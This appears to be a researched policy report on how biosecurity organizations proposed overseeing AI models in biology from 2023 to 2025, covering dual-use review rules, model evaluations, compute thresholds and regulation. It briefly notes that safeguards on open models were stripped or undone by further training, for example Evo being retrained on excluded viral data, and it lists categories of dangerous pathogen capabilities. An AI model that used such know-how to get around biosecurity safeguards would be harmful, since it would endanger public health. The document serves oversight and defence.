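# Biosecurity organizations' proposals for oversight of AI-enabled biological research, 2023–2025

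## How does oversight of dual-use biology work, and where do AI models fall outside it?

Biosecurity is the effort to keep pathogens, toxins and the knowledge of how to make them away from people who would misuse them. In American research laboratories, much of that effort has consisted of reviewing individual experiments. By 2023 there was also concern that AI models might help someone design or build a dangerous pathogen, but the reviewers had no mandate to examine the models. Between 2023 and 2025, four organizations proposed ways to oversee them. Some of the proposals extended the existing review of experiments, and others bypassed it.

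The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a private nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers and advises governments, industry and international bodies. Its main text on AI is *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (October 2023). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is an academic center that studies epidemics and advises officials in the United States and abroad. Its researchers and outside co-authors argued for governing biological AI models in the journal *Science* in August 2024. Helena is a private organization that brings together people from government, science and business to work on global problems. In July 2023, it issued a statement to policymakers and AI developers based on a meeting of experts it had convened. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to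 advise Congress and the executive branch. The commission delivered its main report in April 2025.

### Review inside the institution

Dual-use research has legitimate purposes, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) acknowledged in *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014) that this definition, taken literally, covers a great deal of biology. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the much smaller category of life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply, with serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The label does not forbid the work or its publication, but it does mean that someone has to assess the risks and decide what to do about them.

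A separate body of law, the select agent regulations, controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and how they must secure them. DURC review also covers information, which those regulations do not, so it is the existing form of oversight most similar to any scheme for overseeing AI models.

The U.S. Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) began with the agencies that fund research. It required federal agencies to review the projects they funded or conducted and identify those that met two criteria. The project had to use one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian flu. It also had to be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily, changing which hosts it infects or defeating a vaccine. If such a project also met the policy's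 definition of dual use research of concern (DURC), the agency weighed its risks and benefits and developed a mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The plan could change the experiment's design, add security measures or specify how and when to publish. If such measures were not enough, the agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse funding.

In 2014, the U.S. Government issued its *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, which took effect in September 2015 and made universities and other laboratories responsible for their own reviews alongside the federal one. The stated reason was that institutions know best what happens in their own facilities.

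Suppose a university virologist wants to study how avian flu could come to infect new species. The virus is on the list, so she must notify her university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with the expertise to judge such work. She must also say whether she thinks any of the seven effects is likely. The IRE confirms the agent and decides for itself whether any of the effects applies. If none does, the review stops, though she must keep watching for changes as the work goes on. Here "alters the host range" applies, so the IRE carries out a risk assessment and decides whether the project is DURC. Either way, the university has 30 days to tell the funding agency.

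If the answer is yes, the IRE weighs the expected benefits against the risks and drafts a mitigation plan with her and the agency. The university must submit the draft within 90 days. The agency must first respond within 30 days and should finalize the plan within 60. She should not do the research until the agency approves the plan, and the IRE then reviews it at least once a year. An institution that doesn't comply can lose funding for the project and for its other federally funded life sciences research.

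### Pandemic pathogens and the merger of 2024

A second review process developed alongside this one for a narrower and more worrying class of research. In 2011, two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 avian flu brought the phrase "gain of function" into public debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The phrase covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, but the debate was about pathogens that might start a pandemic. In October 2014, the government announced a pause in funding for some of this research. The pause lasted until December 2017, when NIH issued its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

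NIH was able to lift its funding pause on gain-of-function research because its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced a new review procedure in the *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The framework covered any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" rather than a list of agents. It defined this as a pathogen that deliberate enhancement had made likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The definition excluded pathogens found in nature and strains that come from disease surveillance or vaccine production. When a funding agency expected a proposal to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a multidisciplinary HHS group before awarding any money. The group assessed the proposal against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether there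 was a safer way to answer the same question. It recommended against funding any proposal that failed one or more of the criteria, but the agency made the formal decision.

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged the two reviews. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sorts research into two categories and puts work that fits both into the second. This policy or its predecessors formed the background to everything the four organizations wrote, though a July 2026 policy has since replaced it.

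| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | DURC | Work likely to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), or an extinct pandemic pathogen |
| Pathogens | All select agents, all Risk Group 4 pathogens and most of Risk Group 3 (4 being NIH's highest grade of hazard) | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that the work would turn into such a pathogen |
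| Outcomes that bring it into scope | Nine, among them greater transmissibility, greater virulence and a novel toxin | Four: greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or work with an extinct pandemic pathogen or a known PEPP |
| Who reviews | IRE, then funding agency | IRE, then funding agency and a panel at department level |
| Progress reports | Every year | Twice a year |

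The review sequence is much as before. The investigator flags the work in the grant proposal. If the agency rates the science favorably and is considering funding it, the institution's IRE classifies the research, weighs it and drafts a plan. The main change is that the policy covers more research. The 2014 list had 15 agents and toxins, whereas the select agent list alone had 68 in August 2024, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The definition of DURC also widened to include results that someone could misapply after "only minor" modification.

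Even so, the numbers at any one university were small. *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* (Bohn, Betteken and colleagues, 2025), a webinar for research administrators, described preparations at several campuses. Cornell had identified 22 research groups working with relevant agents. Penn State expected the policy to affect eight projects, four of them federally funded.

### Two kinds of model

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different kinds of system. Large language models (LLMs) are the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn mainly from text. Biological design tools (BDTs), which NTI calls "biodesign tools", learn from biological data such as DNA and protein sequences, and scientists use them to design proteins or other parts of living systems. The technology overlaps, since some BDTs are language models trained on biological sequences instead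 of text, but the users overlap much less.

The concern about LLMs remains that they may enable more people to attempt harm that experts already know how to cause. Carter and colleagues, who interviewed more than 30 experts, concluded that a malicious person with little knowledge of biology could use an LLM to learn which pathogens might cause a catastrophe, how people obtain them and where to find equipment or contractors. But they thought such a person would still need money, materials, a laboratory and practical skill that comes only from hands-on experience. Some of the experts also doubted that a chatbot offered much more than a search engine. These judgements describe the models of 2023, and LLMs have become far more capable since.

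Biological design tools (BDTs) might instead expand what experts can do. An LLM in 2023 was unlikely to produce a toxin or pathogen design that was not already in the literature, but a BDT might produce one that does not exist in nature and is possibly more harmful than any that would evolve. Protein design was the most mature branch, with tools such as RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN already generating new sequences to users' specifications. Carter and colleagues considered it an open question whether any tool would be able to design something as complicated as a whole pathogen, partly because biologists have so little data linking sequences to functions. Using a BDT also took training, and every design still needed testing in the lab.

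The division may not last. The same authors expected developers to connect the two, so that an LLM would take a request in plain English and pass it to a design tool. A novice would then be able to do some of what a specialist can.

### Where the review stops

Neither kind of model fits the procedure that the virologist went through. The first reason is that every version of the procedure starts only when research involves a biological agent, and a model developer may never handle one. The U.S. Government's 2014 policy expressly includes bioinformatics and modeling in its definition of "life sciences", so a computational project counts as life-sciences research, but it still falls outside the policy if it doesn't involve an agent.

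When OSTP put the institutional policy out for comment in *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), it asked whether the policy should also cover in silico experiments, those done wholly by computer, on the biology of the 15 agents. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records only two comments in favor and two more that asked for guidance if the scope expanded. OSTP kept to research that "directly involves" the agents in non-attenuated (not weakened) form, reasoning that institutional review would be new to many institutions. The 2024 policy still left in silico work outside its requirements, though it encouraged institutions to review some of it voluntarily.

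For example, the first question on Cornell's draft checklist, which Bohn and colleagues reproduced, is whether the research involves any agent or toxin on the list. A computer scientist who trains a protein model on public sequence data would have little reason to tick "yes".

The policies are conditions attached to federal grants and contracts, not statutes, so privately funded research generally falls outside them, as the Congressional Research Service noted. The 2014 rules did cover some of it, because a university with any federal money for life sciences had to review all its work on the 15 agents, whoever funded that work. An institution with no such money was only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and the 2024 policy has similar wording. A biological design tool from a university laboratory falls outside review because no one has handled an agent, even though the university may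 well take federal money and have an institutional review entity in place. The most advanced LLMs come mainly from private companies, and they usually fall outside review both for that reason and because the company lacks the relevant federal funding.

The last mismatch is that an IRE reviews a project, while a model stays in use after its developers have finished with it. The IRE knows the project's strain, protocol, building and people, and the plan it drafts binds those people for as long as the work lasts. Under the U.S. Government's 2024 policy, an investigator who gets an unexpected result of the listed kind must stop and report it. Carter and colleagues found that protein design tools are typically open source, and that some run on public platforms, where users don't need their own computing equipment. Anyone who downloads such a tool can copy it, alter it and use it for purposes its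 developers never had in mind.

DURC review has always dealt with publication, and a mitigation plan can cover the release of results and data. A published paper is as hard to recall as a released model, but reviewers can read the paper's findings beforehand, while a model produces new designs each time someone uses it. Under the 2024 policy, reviewers consider outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". A committee can usually judge this likelihood for an experiment with a known virus, but for a model it would have to estimate what unknown users will ask for and which of them have a laboratory.

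## Which proposals would keep review inside research institutions?

The most direct way to close that gap would be to have the IRE review models as well as experiments. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises HHS, considered computational research before any of the four organizations published. In February 2022, the White House asked the board to evaluate the DURC policy and the framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the board reported in early 2023. According to Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, it wanted one unified policy and a wider range of research under federal review. It recommended that the government keep assessing the risks and benefits of in silico experiments, but did not recommend bringing them under review.

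Many virologists thought the board had already gone too far. They expected the wider scope to cover vaccine development and other work whose benefits far outweigh its risks, and to overburden reviewers. OSTP, which had to write the new policy, then asked for public comment in its *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023), including on whether in silico work should require risk assessment and review. OSTP had asked a similar question in 2013 and had then left such work out.

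### The replies to OSTP

Most of *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), by the innovation policy think tank Institute for Progress, is about making institutional review more reliable. The think tank wanted the institution, not the investigator, to be responsible for identifying dual-use research of concern, because laboratories often don't follow the method they propose for spotting it. It suggested that the Institutional Biosafety Committee, the campus body that already reviews work with engineered DNA, could do this.

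It would also have NIH check on the committees far more than before. NIH might certify institutions for how well they report and count the certificate in their favor when they apply for grants. The agency would run spot audits and re-examine a sample of reviews, since institutions define DURC differently. Committees would get a helpdesk and an online questionnaire modeled on the Dual-Use Quickscan, a Dutch self-assessment tool. Institutions short of staff could ask for a budget line for oversight in their grants. A team of forecasters at NIH would estimate how likely an experiment was to push a pathogen past a set level of transmissibility or virulence.

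For AI models, the Institute for Progress instead wanted the revised policy to specify which computational tools should face limits on public access, such as algorithms that could reasonably be expected to be used for predicting virulence or transmissibility. In particular, it suggested reconsidering the open-sourcing of the most advanced biological design tools. The NSABB, or a workshop of experts from industry and academia that might meet every year, would work out the safeguards. Campus committees would have almost no part in this. They could perhaps use the resulting list in their own reviews, which would be easier than judging each model from scratch, but the comment doesn't connect the list to campus review.

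Researchers at Johns Hopkins also replied, in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023). P3CO is the government's 2017 framework on enhanced pathogens. The lead signatories included Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and David Relman of Stanford, and 22 others also signed. All signed as individuals, so the response is not an official position of the Center for Health Security. Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero later helped write a detailed proposal for reviewing biological AI models before anyone builds them.

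In *UC Comments on OSTP's RFI on Proposed Changes to DURC and P3CO*, the University of California, one of the country's largest university systems, supported an update but warned that a broad, risk-based framework could overburden institutions, distract from the most dangerous research and slow useful work, including in silico work. It preferred to keep a clear list of what needs review and to give federal agencies a larger role in assessing risk. The university has an obvious interest in a lighter workload, but its request for less discretion matters because any plan to have campus committees review AI models depends on institutions like it.

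### Helena's statement

Helena's statement came out before OSTP's request. The organization became involved in this area through a dispute over DEEP VZN, a $125 million program backed by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The program planned to collect wildlife samples in Africa, Asia and Latin America, characterize up to 12,000 unknown viruses and publish their genomes. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2024), a later edition of Helena's project page, says Helena objected to the program in 2022. Helena worried about laboratory accidents, and also that AI would let many more people use the published sequences. USAID ended the program in July 2023.

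Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* grew out of a six-month consultation, begun in January 2023, with nearly 100 experts from universities, government, public health and industry. Many of them thought weak oversight left room for accidents, deliberate misuse and the publication of dangerous information. Helena then brought senior people from these fields to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center for two and a half days. Mark Dybul, a physician and Helena member, wrote the resulting chairperson's statement with their input. Many attendees held government posts and contributed under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. A group of experts endorsed the statement publicly.

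The statement made six recommendations for the near term:

| Recommendation | What Helena asked for | Relation to existing review |
|---|---|---|
| AI task forces | Public-private bodies at the highest executive level, nationally and internationally, with technical working groups under them and protection from undue influence | Outside it |
| The step from digital design to physical organism | Mandatory screening of DNA orders, and ways to cover benchtop synthesizers | Outside it |
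| Guardrails for LLMs, BDTs and other new technologies | Tests of models, possible checks on who uses powerful ones, and possible liability or regulation | Outside it |
| Policy on pathogen research | Updated definitions, reviews graduated by risk, money for safer alternatives, and independent review | Mostly an extension of it |
| Norms for AI-enabled biology | Risk-benefit assessment of research that could cause large-scale harm, norms for datasets, and regular safety reviews by funders | Partly an extension of it |
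| Early warning and response | Better surveillance, protective equipment, medical countermeasures and financing | Separate from it |

The proposals on pathogen research would keep much of the review procedure that virologists already follow. Governments would update their definitions of concerning pathogens to reflect advances in gene synthesis and manufacturing. Graduated review would sort projects by risk so that a committee could focus on the riskiest ones. The IRE's main task is already to weigh risks against benefits, but Helena would also use that assessment to find and fund safer alternatives to the riskiest research.

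Helena wanted similar assessments for AI-biology research that could cause great harm, and asked its proposed working groups to recommend them for "review processes". Its summary of the statement doesn't specify whose processes these would be, so a university committee, a funder or a new public body could do the work.

The call for "independent review mechanisms" departs more clearly from review inside institutions. An IRE judges research by its own institution's staff, so independent review presumably means that someone else makes at least part of the decision. The proposed AI task forces would be even further removed from the institution, at the top of government. They would consider whether to control access to powerful models, "perhaps" through checks on the customer's identity and the purpose of an order, with bodies able to enforce them. These checks concern who may use a finished model,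 not how a research project should proceed. Helena suggested this as something to look into, not as a worked-out licensing scheme.

### What NTI's interviewees suggested

Carter and colleagues reported two more limited ideas from experts they interviewed. Several experts wanted appropriate oversight of AI models, and one way to provide it was for developers, whether companies or academic researchers, to set up their own institutional review so that ethical and dual-use concerns would inform how they build and deploy a model. Many LLM companies already had such a process or were building one. Developers of biodesign tools had not yet adopted one, even though they often work at universities that have review committees for other purposes.

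The other idea was that institutional review bodies could require an evaluation of a model's potential for misuse, and ask about suitable guardrails if the model poses risks. Non-governmental funders could also require evaluations of the research they pay for. This would be easier for a committee than Helena's risk-benefit assessment, because members could require someone competent to test a protein model rather than test it themselves. They would still have to interpret the result, and the same interviewees disagreed about how to run such tests and what would make a model "safe".

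The report's own recommendations, which the authors drew up separately, do not cover institutional review. The report recommends that developers carry out evaluations and control access, and that national governments find faster ways of making policy. It therefore does not show that NTI advocates campus review.

### The case for reviewing a model before it exists

The clearest argument for early review is in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), a later Johns Hopkins paper by Hanke, Rath and colleagues, including Inglesby and Cicero. They object that most of the debate about biological AI models concerns evaluations and built-in safeguards, which apply only once a model exists. By then its developers are under pressure to publish, and nobody can recall the weights if they are released openly. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, fewer than 1.5 percent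 of which had any safeguards against misuse.

Some precautions are also possible only before training, or are much cheaper then. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left some viral sequences out of the training data, which made the model worse at virus-related tasks but preserved its overall function. A reviewer who sees the plan early can ask for a similar exclusion. This protection is far from complete, because others can restore the missing ability by training the model further on viral data. Early review also lets a team budget for later testing or restricted access, instead of learning the cost when the paper is ready.

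The paper argues that many biological models have a stated purpose from the start, which answers the objection that a committee can't predict what a model will do. That objection applies more to general-purpose LLMs, which may pick up dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Researchers built EVEScape, for example, to predict which viral mutations escape the immune system, so a committee could have recognized the concern from the proposal alone.

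Under the scheme that Hanke and colleagues propose, the principal investigator of a university team planning a similar model today would flag it if the team could reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting immune escape, or intended to train it on sensitive pathogen data. An institutional board would then assess how severe the capability is, how likely the model is to have it and how many pathogens the model would work on. The board would also consider whether the model would outperform those already available and how openly the team means to release it.

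The board separately scores the benefits, including whether the model has a clear near-term use in public health and whether a less risky approach would serve as well. It combines the scores and recommends precautions, some of which may apply only later. For instance, the team might agree in advance to offer the finished model only to approved users if tests show that it can predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses it never saw in training. As a last resort, the board can recommend that the team not build the model.

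This is close to what an IRE does with an experiment, and the authors borrow the 2024 policy's test of what a researcher can "reasonably anticipate." But they consider existing laboratory frameworks unsuitable for models and want expert groups to write new criteria. They haven't produced a numerical scoring system or tried the scheme on real cases. They would start with voluntary reviews and, if the process proves workable, make them compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm.

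Relying on a model's purpose can miss potential misuse. Walsh and Gronvall found few AI tools whose outputs would normally fall under the rules for pathogen research, and many more built for other purposes that someone might misuse. A tool for improving therapeutic proteins could in theory help someone alter a viral protein. Hanke and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities are harder to anticipate in broad "foundation" models, and want developers to consider how easily someone could adapt these models. Even so, the review will work best for models like EVEScape, whose intended use is nearly the same as the worrying one.

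### Who would do the reviewing?

Existing committees have the advantage that they already meet, can question the investigator, and see a project before it is finished. It is more doubtful that they understand AI. Walsh and Gronvall interviewed 21 people between May and July 2024 and analyzed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. Most did not routinely use AI in their research, and most were unfamiliar with red-teaming and other ways of evaluating models. After the first few interviews, Walsh and Gronvall therefore narrowed that part of the discussion to what evidence would show that a model could design a novel pathogen.

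This was a small group, and the researchers did not ask whether its members sat on review committees. Some of the 84 people contacted declined because they felt they knew too little about AI, so the sample may overstate how much virologists knew about it. The study also dates from 2024, and presumably more virologists use these tools now. Still, a university would naturally turn to virologists for an opinion on a pathogen model.

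The interviewees' answers also point to a problem that training won't easily fix. Most wanted laboratory data before they would believe that a model could design a novel pathogen, and none said that computer results alone would be enough. A committee that reviews a model before it is trained has neither kind of evidence. It also couldn't ask for the experiment later, because the interviewees saw significant risk and little benefit in making a suspected new pathogen just to test a model. Several also objected that "novel pathogen" has no clear meaning, since the term could mean a slight variant of SARS-CoV-2 or something with a function never seen before. Biologists have some scientific basis for anticipating the result of an experiment, but they often can't see how an AI model arrives at its output.

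Hanke and colleagues concede that reviewers would need to know about AI, biosecurity and national security, a combination they call "very scarce and hard to scale across review bodies". Some of the relevant intelligence is classified. They propose training materials for biosafety committees, at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymized registry of past decisions. The registry may matter most, because a single institution would see few cases. But a shared registry and shared reviewers would move some of the work outside the institution, which weakens the argument for putting review there.

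Incentives are another weak point. The Johns Hopkins scheme relies on principal investigators to flag their own models, and the authors acknowledge that investigators might not do so if they expect to lose money or future grants. In 2023, the Institute for Progress had tried to address this problem by proposing that the institution be responsible for identifying risky work. That helps if the institution knows what its computer scientists are doing, but a biosafety committee may not know.

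The IRE model is much weaker outside universities, because there is often no federal money for an agency to withhold. For companies, Hanke and colleagues propose an ethics board with written guidelines, but warn that it might avoid a delay to protect commercial interests. The LLM companies that NTI's experts had in mind were ahead of universities in reviewing their own models, but each company could decide what its review covered and whether to act on the findings.

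Private funders could fill part of this gap. NTI runs the International Bio Funders Compact, whose members promise to review projects for biosafety and biosecurity before funding them. Several members fund work that involves AI, but when Hanke and colleagues wrote, NTI's guidance for these reviews did not yet apply to in silico work. Self-funded developers with no institution would still face no review. Compulsory review for everyone else could make matters worse if it is slow, since developers might move to places with poor oversight.

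The proposals differ in how much of the IRE they would keep. For experiments on pathogens, the Institute for Progress would keep review in the institution under closer federal supervision, and Helena would apparently keep it alongside some independent review. For AI models, NTI's interviewees came closest to using existing committees, which would only have to request an evaluation. Hanke and colleagues would keep an institutional board and the investigator's duty to flag a project, but with new criteria and separate arrangements for companies and funders. Helena would keep only the principle of weighing risks and benefits early and did not settle who would do it. The Institute for Progress would leave models to a federal policy on which tools the public may have.

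## What would government evaluation of biological AI models involve?

An evaluator can test a finished model and use the results to decide how its developer may release it, while a committee that reviews a model before it exists has to guess what it will be able to do. Since early 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has asked the federal government to develop such tests. It first asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told NIST to produce guidance and benchmarks for testing AI systems, including for biosecurity. NIST can advise companies on how to test a model but can't make them do it. Over the next two years, the Center changed its proposed solution to that problem several times but changed its testing method much less.

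### From pandemic risks to capabilities

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, asked NIST to begin with two classes of risk. In the first, an AI system makes it easier to bring back a virus with pandemic potential that is extinct or survives only in laboratories and repositories. In the second, it helps someone create a new or enhanced biological agent that could start a pandemic. People might have no immunity to either kind of agent, whereas circulating strains are unlikely to start a pandemic because many people have some protection against them.

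Anthrax, toxins and other agents that don't spread easily between people come lower on this list. The authors accept that these are dangerous but argue that NIST had limited time and should start with harms that nobody could contain. The drawback is that a developer who tested only for pandemic risks might miss a model that made an anthrax attack easier, and such an attack could kill a great many people.

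Whether a model "could help start a pandemic" is too general a question to test. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, a July 2024 preprint by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, therefore proposed basing evaluations on "capabilities of concern", meaning particular things a model might be able to do. It took its seven headings from the DURC policy then in force and gave examples of what AI might contribute under each. The journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, published in May 2025, instead follows the two categories of the 2024 policy.

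*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* lists nine Category 1 headings: transmissibility, virulence, toxicity, stability or dissemination in the environment, host range, evasion of detection, resistance to preventive or therapeutic measures, disruption of existing immunity, and susceptibility of a host population. Evaluators would start with the four Category 2 headings, which match the 2024 policy's outcomes for pandemic pathogens.

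Borrowing the older policy's headings avoids a long argument, because scientists and officials had already spent years deciding which experimental results were worrying. A result that once took months of laboratory work is no less worrying if a model can predict it. But the proposal omits the older policy's list of agents, on the grounds that lists give false security, since a model might help design something that no list contains. Developers would lose some certainty without a list. The University of California had asked OSTP for a clear one in 2023 because institutions find a list easier to apply.

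Most capabilities on the new list were still prospective. Of the examples Pannu and colleagues gave in 2025, they considered only one, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realized and scientifically validated.

### Testing without making the dangerous thing

Evaluators can test an LLM by asking it questions and grading the answers. They can also run an "uplift" trial, which compares the performance of participants who use the model with that of participants who have only the internet. Neither method suits a protein model, which outputs sequences or structures rather than sentences. It is also unclear what a control group would use in place of a specialized design tool.

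The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST, suggests starting with tests that developers already use to show how good their models are. Its main example is ESM3, a large protein model. ESM3's developers removed sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins from the training data of one version but not another, then compared how well the two versions predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins.

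The correct answers came from existing experiments in which biologists had made many mutated versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. ProteinGym, a public collection, holds 217 datasets from such experiments. The version without the viral data did worse on viral proteins but not much worse on other proteins. The comparison tested both a worrying ability and a safeguard without anyone making a virus.

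The Center wanted AISI to turn this into an easy-to-use test for every model that can generate sequences or structures, and eventually into a suite of tests covering the main capabilities of concern. With a shared suite, small academic teams would not have to invent their own tests. Results would also be comparable, which a regulator would need in order to treat developers alike.

A model that can predict the effect of a mutation may not be able to design a working pathogen. The Center advises against testing this directly by asking the model for a more transmissible virus and checking whether the design works. The model might produce a harmful design that nobody had before, and laboratory checks could then create the organism. Even a computer program that scored how harmful the designs were could help someone make them more dangerous. If the government ran such tests, other countries might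 mistake them for a weapons program.

The Center proposes proxy tests instead. Evaluators might, for example, ask a model to design a more transmissible version of a harmless microbe, then check the design in the laboratory. *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn* (Pillay, 2024) reports that Bloomfield and colleagues made a similar suggestion in *Science*. They would use a model's ability to produce a new benign pathogen as a proxy for its ability to produce a deadly one.

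Proxies would supply some of the laboratory evidence that the virologists interviewed by Walsh and Gronvall wanted before they would trust a model's designs. But a proxy is useful only if success with the harmless organism predicts success with the dangerous one, and evaluators can't check this directly without doing the experiment they are trying to avoid. A model may also be far more accurate about a well-studied harmless virus than about a rare and lethal one, or the reverse. In its texts, the Center explains why proxies are safer but does not show how well they predict results with dangerous organisms.

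Publication involves a similar trade-off. A malicious person might learn from the full results which model to use and for what, so the Center would share them only through a secure platform. It concedes that earlier federal reviews of enhanced pathogens drew criticism for their secrecy. As a compromise, it proposes publishing part of the method and giving some outside experts secure access to the rest.

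### What happens after a bad result

In their February 2024 response, Pannu and colleagues wrote that if releasing a system would give people new information for creating a pandemic pathogen, its developer should not release it publicly until it has changed the system or added strong guardrails that users can't remove by further training. This condition is hard to meet for a model with open weights. Researchers had already stripped the safeguards from downloadable LLMs at low cost.

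Under the proposal, a dangerous capability would not always lead to a ban. Vaccine developers may need a model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity, and the benefits of giving it to them may exceed the risks. NIST's guidance would therefore have to explain when a model's developer should alter it, when the developer should restrict access, and when the developer may go ahead.

By 2025, Pannu and colleagues had made this more explicit. They proposed that evaluators set a threshold for each capability in advance, with a matching response, and that developers disclose what they will do before they train and test the model. A company that waits for the results before choosing a response would be tempted to decide they are acceptable. The paper proposes no thresholds of its own but cites those LLM companies had chosen, such as Anthropic's early trigger of a 25 percent gain in accuracy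 on bioweapons questions over using Google alone. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a model that predicts host range, for example.

Evaluators would also need to test whether the safeguards work. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) out of its training data. Within weeks, according to the July 2024 preprint by Pannu and colleagues, other scientists had trained the open model further on such viruses. The evidence on whether leaving data out works is also mixed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites the ESM3 result as evidence that it does, but also cites a study of a different protein model, OpenFold, in which removing whole groups of protein shapes from the training data barely affected the model's performance on those shapes.

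### Which models would need testing?

There are only dozens of major LLMs, but hundreds and perhaps thousands of biological models, most of which pose little risk. Testing them all would waste government effort and burden many scientists, so a government needs a way to pick out the few that matter. The 2023 executive order used computing power. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication). For other models, the threshold was a thousand times higher, at 10^26. The order did not prohibit the release of models above these thresholds.

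Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can estimate the figure with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. If developers train on the same data twice, they count its tokens twice.

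The larger version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single letter of DNA. This gives:

C ≈ 6 × (4.0 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Evo 2's training compute was therefore about 22 times the biological threshold and about 1/45 of the general one. The formula is approximate because it was developed for transformers, the design behind most LLMs, and Evo 2's design is somewhat different. The margins are large enough that this is unlikely to change which threshold Evo 2 exceeds.

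The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported the threshold in December 2024, reasoning that the models trained with the most computing power will generally be the most capable. But it described 10^23 operations as the frontier at the time and wanted the threshold revised regularly, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. It also did not want the government to rely on computing power alone, because a small model trained on the right data might be more dangerous than a large one trained on a broader range of data.

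A small model can easily fall below the threshold, even if its only purpose is to predict how a virus evades antibodies. By the same formula, a hypothetical protein model with 650 million parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would need about 3.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Further training of an existing model takes even less compute. Training a model the size of Evo 2 on another billion tokens of viral data would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, around one nine-thousandth of the original training run.

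Pillay reports that Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in *Science*, wanted regulators to focus at first on models trained on biological data with very large amounts of computing power, and on models of any size trained on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely available. In December 2024 the Center added a third trigger, a developer's own claim that its model has a capability of concern. This catches openly advertised tools, but a developer could avoid scrutiny by describing its model in vaguer terms.

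The same team has since dropped computing power from at least one proposal. The 2026 scheme of Hanke and colleagues for reviewing models before development has only two triggers, expected capabilities and sensitive training data. Those triggers suit a university committee, which can ask an investigator what a model is for. A government that has to find models it doesn't know about may still want a computing threshold, since computing power is one of the few things it can measure without assessing the biology.

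### Who could make developers comply?

The August 2024 *Science* article *AI and Biosecurity* is the Center's clearest call for binding regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues, from Stanford, Fordham and Johns Hopkins, wanted national governments to pass laws and set mandatory rules for advanced biological models. Pillay reports that specialists in AI, ethics and infectious disease would help governments design a "battery of tests" to run on models before release. Officials could then use the results to decide whether to restrict access and how far.

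The article uses existing dual-use oversight mainly as a precedent. The authors argue that society should not rely on voluntary promises for the most dangerous models, since it doesn't rely on them when a laboratory handles live Ebola virus. Their proposal keeps the existing system's focus on a small, high-risk part of biology and its weighing of benefits against risks, but drops its usual link to federal funding. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* quotes them as wanting the government to cover high-consequence models "whether or not they were developed with federal funding assistance", so a private company would face the same tests as a university.

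The Center made a more modest proposal in its response to AISI four months later, partly because AISI worked with developers on voluntary tests and could not order anyone to take part. The Center asked AISI to build the evaluation suite and write guidance, but said that the government "cannot be expected to evaluate every model". Outside companies would do much of the testing, and federal grants might include money to pay them. Many academic developers would have little reason to volunteer, so the Center suggested regulation or funders' conditions as an incentive.

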